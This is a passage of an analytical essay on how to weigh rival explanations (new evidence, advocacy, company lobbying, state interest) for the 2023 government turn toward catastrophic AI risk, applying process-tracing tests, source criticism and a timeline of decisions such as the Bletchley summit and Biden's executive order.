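The first three claims have decent support. The fourth would justify the word "shaped", but records of who hired and paid Buchanan can't establish it. Anthropic's letter shows that the company liked the policy after the government had adopted it, which could be true even if Buchanan never considered the company.

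The general idea of chip controls also had support well beyond one university centre, which offers a rival explanation. In its 2021 report, the national security commission had recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China behind, and the commissioners included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The commission isn't a wholly independent source, however, because Matheny was one of its 15 members. In any case, chip controls were aimed at China, so even proof that donors were behind them wouldn't explain why Biden took up catastrophic risk.

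Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who opposed Biden's approach to AI, had criticised this kind of hiring in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He wrote of "reasonable concerns" that the borrowed staff were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and he named Moskovitz. That concern is fair to raise about any such arrangement. But he also claimed that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside" to advance an "anti-competitive agenda". He would need evidence that a company gave instructions or that an official acted on its behalf, which payroll records don't contain. His office didn't respond to the Examiner.

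Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed the law and the ethics rules "scrupulously", and that his only bosses had been Biden and Biden's senior aides. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. As in his interviews in and after office, he was defending his record. His reply covers whether the arrangement was legal and who his boss was, but leaves open whether officials from one research centre brought a shared view of AI with them, which could happen without anyone breaking a rule.

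The Examiner made much the same point, writing that the two men's ties to the centre didn't mean that the centre or its donors had dictated their opinions, because donors often support people who already agree with them. It added that, according to some, this still makes wealthy donors' preferences more prominent in policy debates. That kind of influence is more plausible than the kind the headline suggests. Open Philanthropy's money helped build a centre full of people who took AI and China seriously, and when the White House needed such people, the centre's founder knew a suitable candidate.

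Other documents could test the stronger claim. A list of the people Matheny considered for the job would show whether he looked outside his old workplace. Buchanan's emails with the centre, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic would show whether any of them asked him for anything. Drafts of the chip rules might show what he changed.

Records of the advice itself are harder to get than payroll records. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the president's closest advisers or the National Security Council, and agencies can withhold records of their internal deliberations. Outsiders are therefore likely to learn how an adviser was paid years before they learn what he advised, which makes money look like the most important part of the story even if it wasn't.

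### Why records mislead too

People often write official documents to reassure or impress. The 2016 White House report on AI described people comparing the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Bill Hibbard (2016), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, suspected that the White House writers knew this comparison was too modest and chose it "to avoid alarming the public". He was guessing, but if he was right, the report's calm about superintelligence may also have been partly meant to reassure.

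British ministers had nearly the opposite incentive in 2021, because they were presenting the country as an "AI superpower". Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021), in *Innovation and opportunity*, read the strategy primarily as a "signalling" document. A line about taking general AI seriously requires very little of a government and can please researchers it wants to attract. So the strategy is better evidence of what ministers wanted people to think than of what worried them.

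The American commission's preface is a smaller example. In it, the commissioners named transparency as one of two guiding principles and reported releasing more than 2,500 pages in response to freedom of information requests. They didn't mention in the preface that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, had sued for access to the commission's records and meetings, or that a federal judge had ruled in 2019 and 2020 that the open-records and open-meetings laws applied to the commission. The page count may well be accurate, but the lawsuit and rulings make it weaker evidence of a commitment to transparency.

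Somebody also chooses which records the public sees. The commission withheld classified material, which may contain its frankest discussion of military disasters. Litigants publish the emails that help their case. MIRI openly selected the responses to the White House that dealt with AI safety and long-term outcomes, which was reasonable for its readers. But someone who saw only MIRI's selection might think that most of the 161 respondents were thinking about superintelligence.

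Some conversations were never written down, or the record wasn't kept. In December 2023 Sunak told Britain's Covid-19 inquiry that he no longer had his WhatsApp messages from the pandemic, when he was chancellor, because he had changed phones several times without backing them up. Those messages had nothing to do with AI, but if he handled messages about the Bletchley summit the same way, historians won't have those either.

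Under the UK's 20-year rule, most surviving government papers from 2023 should reach the National Archives in the early 2040s. They will probably include the plans for the summit and the briefings for Sunak's meeting with the three chief executives. If Sunak made a decision during a phone call, the first document in the file may be a civil servant's note on how to carry it out, and a reader could easily conclude that the civil servant had the idea.

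## How should a reader weigh the rival explanations?

Readers can compare the four explanations without waiting for the National Archives if they accept less than proof. Political scientists often have to work from histories whose authors had something at stake, and some of their methods work equally well on a magazine article about AI.

### A procedure

A reader who meets a confident account of the 2023 turn can take it through six steps.

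1. Break the account into separate claims, keeping what happened apart from why it happened and whether it was good.
2. For each claim, ask how the author could know it. They may have been in the room, read a document or heard it from someone else.
3. Find the original source. If five articles lead back to one, count one.
4. Discount for the author's position only where the support is thin. If the author cites a law, read the law.
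5. Look for statements against interest, and check that they really cost the author something.
6. See what writers on the other side admit.

Many people start with the fourth step, looking up who pays the author, because it is the easiest. It takes a minute, while finding the original source can take a day.

Ronan Farrow remarked that Altman helped the Biden administration craft its executive order on AI. This supports the company explanation only if Altman advised officials, they used his advice, and the advice concerned catastrophic risk rather than, say, privacy. Altman could have told Farrow about the advice, but only officials would know whether they used it, and nobody has published the original source. The support is therefore weak, so Farrow's and Altman's positions start to matter. Farrow was discussing an article critical of Altman, and influence in Washington makes Altman seem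 more alarming. If Altman was the source, he may have exaggerated his own importance.

Neither man's statement would be against his interest. But a White House spokeswoman acknowledged that staff held many meetings while Biden developed his AI policy. So Altman probably did advise officials, but what became of his advice is unknown.

### Four tests

*Process tracing* is a social-science method that tests explanations of a single case by looking for the traces each should have left. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the tests by whether the trace must exist if the explanation is true, and whether finding it would be enough to establish the explanation.

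A piece of evidence is a *straw in the wind* if it is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish an explanation. Musk's visit to the West Wing seven weeks before Biden signed the order slightly favours the explanation that technology leaders influenced it, but he could have influenced the order without visiting, and the visit may have had no effect. Several such pieces of evidence can together give stronger support, provided they don't all come from the same person.

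In a *hoop test*, the trace must exist if the explanation is true. An explanation that fails is rejected, while one that passes remains only a possibility. The claim that Hogarth brought about the Bletchley summit as chair of the AI taskforce fails, because Sunak announced the summit before he announced the appointment. But if the claim is instead that Hogarth persuaded ministers informally that spring, the date of his appointment hardly matters. Collier makes a similar point about a timid suspect in a Sherlock Holmes story, whose manner rules him out only if one assumes that timid men never commit savage murders.

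A *smoking gun* is enough to establish an explanation, but its absence doesn't refute one. The email in which RAND's Jeff Alstott said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff is a smoking gun for the claim that someone at RAND tried to persuade Congress. He would have made the same attempt even if POLITICO had never seen the email. The email is only a *straw in the wind*, or weak evidence, for the larger claim that RAND changed what the government did.

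A *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Such tests are rare in social science, though they are easier to find for small questions. For instance, records of Ben Buchanan's White House salary show that taxpayers paid it, which rules out his old centre's donors. No known document settles why governments took up catastrophic risk.

In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends newer work that treats the answers to his two questions as matters of degree and applies Bayes' rule. The table shows an example of this with invented numbers, for an explanation that a reader initially thinks is 30% likely.

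| Test | Chance of the trace if the explanation is true | Chance of the trace if it is false | New probability if the trace turns up | New probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 55% | 45% | 34% | 26% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 93% | 23% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 98% | 2% |

The last column applies only when somebody has looked where the trace would be. Outsiders can't yet search most of Sunak's files, so their not having found decisive evidence there doesn't count for or against any explanation.

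Collier's running example is the Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which the detective rules out the human suspects and concludes that a racehorse kicked its trainer to death. Elimination works in the story because only one suspect could have struck the blow. It wouldn't work for the 2023 turn, because all four explanations could be partly true and evidence for one needn't count against another. The addendum makes the same correction and credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with a fuller account of how rival explanations can relate.

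### Choosing one's historians

A reader can apply every test correctly and still go wrong by starting from a lopsided set of histories. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, warned that social scientists often make this mistake when they test theories against facts taken from historians. Historians disagree, partly because they have different implicit theories about what matters, and scholars tend to be most convinced by the histories that match what they already expect. They therefore test a theory against evidence that favors it, without noticing that they have selected it that way.

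A reader could easily choose sources on 2023 that support only one explanation. Someone who favours the company explanation could rely on Hao and on Bordelon's remarks about who benefits from licences, while someone who favours the advocacy explanation could use Clarke, the rest of Bordelon and a few reports to donors. Each would have a respectable list of sources and would not notice that anything was missing.

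Lustick recommends studying how historians disagree, and not treating any one history as the past itself. He suggests that a scholar can openly adopt one school of historians and accept its limits, try to explain why the schools disagree, or rely mainly on claims that historians with different outlooks share. At the very least, the scholar can explain in print why they preferred one account to another. For the 2023 turn, shared claims are probably the most useful. Hao and Mallaby, for example, agree that many people at AI companies sincerely fear what they are building.

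The political scientist Jørgen Møller has continued Lustick's work. Møller (2022), in *The Problem of History*, points out that people often base their beliefs about the past on narratives written long afterwards, on outdated research or on a single biased source from the time. Records from 2023 can therefore mislead as well as memoirs. In a blog post, Broadstreet's *The Problem of History Revisited*, he sets out five rules for choosing histories:

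- prefer professional historians to social scientists,
- prefer newer work to older,
- check that the author defines terms as you do,
- use specific concepts in place of loose ones, and
- give page references so that others can check.

Two of these rules fit AI policy badly. Few professional historians have written about 2023 yet, and newer articles about Horizon often repeat Bordelon's article and add mistakes. Newer work is therefore better only when it brings new evidence, as the Washington Examiner did when it obtained the records of Buchanan's pay.

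The rules about terms matter more, because "AI safety" can mean preventing human extinction or making sure that a hiring program doesn't discriminate. Buchanan was right to cite the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as evidence that the White House had cared about AI before ChatGPT, but a reader would be wrong to take his remark as being about catastrophic risk.

Møller admits he finds his own rules hard to follow. He suspects this is because his profession rewards clear findings rather than warnings about how uncertain they are. Newspapers and donors are unlikely to be more patient with uncertainty than political scientists.

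### What came before what

A cause has to come before its effect, so checking dates is the easiest hoop test. The table shows whether each of seven decisions came before or after three events: the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Altman's appeal to the Senate for licensing on 16 May 2023. This was probably the best-known request for regulation that an AI company made that spring.

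| Decision | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Altman's testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ministers promise work on catastrophic risks (September 2021) | Before | Before | Before |
| The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China (October 2022) | Before | Before | Before |
| British white paper on AI regulation (29 March 2023) | After | After | Before |
| £100 million for a British AI taskforce (April 2023) | After | After | Before |
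| Sunak announces the summit (7 June 2023) | After | After | After |
| Biden signs the executive order (30 October 2023) | After | After | After |
| Countries agree the Bletchley Declaration (1 November 2023) | After | After | After |

The three decisions that define the turn came after all three events, so the dates alone don't rule out any of the four explanations. The chip restrictions came before all three events, which is another reason not to treat the restrictions as an early part of the turn.

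The two British decisions in the middle are more informative. Two weeks after GPT-4 appeared, a UK government white paper still described existential risk as improbable, and a month later the government was funding a taskforce mainly to help Britain build and use the technology. If the new models alone had changed ministers' minds, we might expect some sign of it by then. But a white paper takes months to write and clear, so officials may have become worried before they could change the text. The two decisions are therefore only weak evidence against the simplest version of the evidence explanation.

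Then, within about five weeks, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to warn about AI in public, Altman testified, Sunak met the three chief executives, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed the extinction statement. Any of these events could have influenced Sunak, and so could having had more time to think about GPT-4.

Public dates can also be later than the ones that matter. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and had outside experts test it before release, so a well-connected official could have heard about it months early. Companies could have lobbied privately before May, so "before" in the last column means before Altman's public appeal, not necessarily before any lobbying.

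Dates also matter when choosing texts. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared how three camps talk about AI risk by taking one manifesto-like text from each: a 2025 statement from MIRI, a 2023 manifesto by Andreessen, and the 2022 research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that Gebru founded. Those choices are reasonable for their aim of comparing worldviews. But a historian using these texts to explain the turn would need an older one from MIRI, because nobody in government could have read the 2025 statement in 2023.

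A reader who knows how 2023 ended will tend to notice the signs that pointed that way. *Reading History Forward* (Møller 2020) discusses how to keep our reason for studying the past from biasing how we read the evidence. One safeguard is to look at what well-informed people expected at the time. In a summer 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit in the effective altruism movement, the journalist Ezra Klein said that attention to AI had fallen over the previous couple of months. He expected Congress to legislate only after something went wrong, such as a death or a huge scam, and he didn't think a pause based on fear of extinction was a winning position.

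Sunak had already announced his summit by then, and Biden signed his order that autumn without waiting for a disaster. Klein was talking mainly about Congress, which passed no licensing law, so he wasn't exactly wrong. Still, he followed the subject closely and didn't think governments were about to act, even when the turn was half over.

### The four explanations compared

For each explanation, the next table lists what a historian should expect to find if it is true, what would count against it, and the best evidence so far.

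| Explanation | Trace it predicts | Trace that would count against it | Best evidence available | Position of whoever supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Internal papers grow more worried as officials learn what new models can do | Papers in which ministers choose the policy first and look for examples later | US officials published possible warning signs in 2016, and GPT-4 arguably showed one of them | A science council that couldn't know what would happen in 2023 |
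| Advocacy | Policies reuse proposals that advocates had already written | Officials drafted the same measures before they heard from advocates | Alstott's email, and Jason Matheny's statement that RAND's analyses had "informed" a major executive action | Reporters looking for hidden influence, and Matheny, who was praising his own organisation |
| Company | Companies ask for a rule before governments adopt it, and it burdens rivals more than them | Companies oppose the rule, or it burdens them most | Altman's call for licences, and Sunak's meeting with three chief executives two weeks before he announced the summit | Altman, with a company to promote, and a British government that wanted to look well connected |
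| State-interest | Governments pursue the same national aims before and after ChatGPT | A government gives up an advantage over its rivals for the sake of safety | British ministers' "AI superpower" ambitions and the US national security commission's focus on China, both from 2021 | Ministers promoting Britain, and commissioners who included technology executives |

Some support for the state-interest explanation comes from people with no stake in defending either government. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise a study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who read AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and treated uncertainty about it as a reason for leadership. Bareis and Katzenbach finished this work before the turn, so hindsight about 2023 can't have shaped their reading. But their result also creates a difficulty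 for the state-interest explanation, because if all four governments wanted to lead in AI, the wish to lead can't explain why Britain chose to do so through safety.

### The company explanation, step by step

The company explanation usually combines three claims: executives drew attention to catastrophic risk, they did so for profit, and their efforts led governments to act.

Readers don't need to discount the first claim for a writer's position, because Altman testified in public and the names on the extinction statement are public. But the statement fits the advocacy explanation at least as well as the company explanation, because it was organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received money from Open Philanthropy.

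The claim that governments acted because of the executives passes the hoop test on dates. Sunak's meeting with them is the best evidence for it, but this evidence is weak, because he would very likely have met them whether they persuaded him or he had already made up his mind and wanted their cooperation. Suppose such a meeting is 90% likely in the first case and 70% likely in the second. Someone who thought it 30% likely that the executives persuaded him should then raise that estimate to about 36%. A civil servant's note from the following day, recording that the meeting had changed Sunak's mind, would be much stronger evidence.

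If the companies wanted a rule that would hurt small competitors, they didn't get one. Altman asked for licences, but neither Biden's order nor the Bletchley Declaration created any. The order's main reporting rule applied only to models trained with more computing than anyone was publicly known to have used when Biden signed it, so it would reach the richest companies first. The companies may have asked for a lot and expected little, or they may have valued the publicity more than any rule. But an explanation that fits whether or not they got the rule they wanted is harder to test.

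On profit, Hao's interviews are evidence against the idea that everyone at the companies was pretending. Clark co-founded a leading company, yet he opposed licensing and accepted the critics' economic argument. That makes it more believable that licences would have favoured companies like his.

Later behaviour can also help a reader weigh the explanations. In "Silver Blaze", Holmes learns that some sheep have gone lame. Their lameness has nothing to do with the death, but it suggests that the trainer had been practising with his knife. Collier calls this an auxiliary outcome, a side effect that supports an account of the main events. Anthropic's backing for SB 53, which exempts smaller companies, is another example. It came two years after the events of 2023, so it could not have caused them. It is only weak evidence against a long-standing plan to crush startups, since a company can change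 its aims in two years.

A modest version of the company explanation remains plausible. Whatever the executives hoped to earn from their warnings, those warnings may well have made it easier for Sunak to treat extinction as a respectable subject for a prime minister. The stronger version, in which companies brought about the turn to keep out competitors, is harder to support because the rules don't match its main prediction.

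### Why the explanations can combine

In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, Klein said he thinks policy usually changes through what political scientists call *punctuated equilibrium*, in which little happens for years and then, after some shock, a great deal happens quickly. Politicians then pick up whatever ideas are available from people they already know and trust, so campaigners need "ideas on the shelf, not in your drawer". Klein said a think-tank report might have only seven readers, five of them congressional staff who had to work on the issue. He had also seen good ideas from LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who worry about AI catastrophe, appear in white papers that circulated in Washington.

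Klein was speaking to a friendly host and giving advice rather than explaining the turn. But his model shows how all four explanations could be partly right. In that account, new AI models were the shock, advocates already had proposals ready, executives said the danger was real, and each government chose measures that suited its national aims.

A combined explanation like this can fit almost anything, so a reader can ask whether any one part would have been enough by itself. Advocacy alone evidently wasn't enough in 2016, when White House officials read the advocates' arguments and decided that the problem could wait. In 2023 every government could see what GPT-4 did, yet Sunak still had to press the others to call AI potentially catastrophic, so the new models weren't enough either. Both comparisons are rough, because the movement had much more money and many more people by 2023, and Britain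 differs from other countries in more than its advisers.

Part of the combined explanation could still prove wrong. If British files from May 2023 turn out to contain detailed plans that drew nothing from earlier proposals, then the advocates' years of preparation mattered much less than the advocates think.

What ended governments' neglect of catastrophic risk may not explain why they had neglected it. Even if advocates caused the turn, governments had not necessarily ignored the danger for lack of advocates. The officials who postponed the problem in 2016 had heard from advocates and were following most of the experts they consulted. Similarly, even if company lobbying caused the turn, that is no reason to think companies had kept governments quiet before, and in 2016 a researcher at OpenAI was suggesting public funding for alignment research.

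One cause can push policy in different directions at different times. Rivalry with China probably helped keep catastrophic risk low on the American agenda in 2021. In 2023 it gave Biden a reason to find out which foreign customers were training powerful models on American computers, and by 2025 companies and politicians were citing it to argue against regulation.

Møller similarly warns in his Broadstreet post that the factors behind an institution's origin may not be the ones that later consolidate it. Britain's Labour government kept the AI Safety Institute that Sunak had set up, renaming it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Labour's reasons for keeping the institute are poor evidence of why Sunak created it.

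### Equal suspicion and splitting the difference

Everyone who has written about the turn has some position. A reader who sees that as a reason for doubt might doubt all the accounts equally and weigh them no further.

But position affects some claims far more than others, even within one book. Hao argues that AI companies resemble empires, so a reader should want more than her word for that. Her report that employees were frightened deserves more trust, because it went against what she had expected to find. Many claims also never reach the fourth step, because a document settles them first. When there is no document, as with Andreessen's meetings, a reader may be unable to choose between the accounts, which is the right result with so little evidence.

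The reader's own position is a more serious worry. People are quicker to look up the funding of a writer they disagree with. Møller and his colleague Svend-Erik Skaaning recommend the "Ulysses Principle", named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. For a reader, this could mean writing down what would count against a favourite explanation before looking for evidence. Imagining the same evidence with the names changed also helps. Someone who thinks the log of Musk's visit proves that technology leaders influenced Biden's order could ask whether an entry for Max Tegmark would prove that the pause campaign did.

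Readers who try hard to be fair often make the opposite mistake and choose a midpoint between rival explanations. Spiked claims that "the weirdos have captured Westminster", while the British government presents its policy as a response to the pace of technology. Neither side has offered evidence for the compromise view that Westminster was half captured. Nothing about the events of 2023 suggests that the four explanations deserve equal credit, either.

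Taking the midpoint between rival accounts also rewards exaggeration, because a more extreme claim moves the midpoint further. The New American reported a $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety as $5.2 billion. The midpoint between those figures is about $2.6 billion, roughly 500 times the actual grant.
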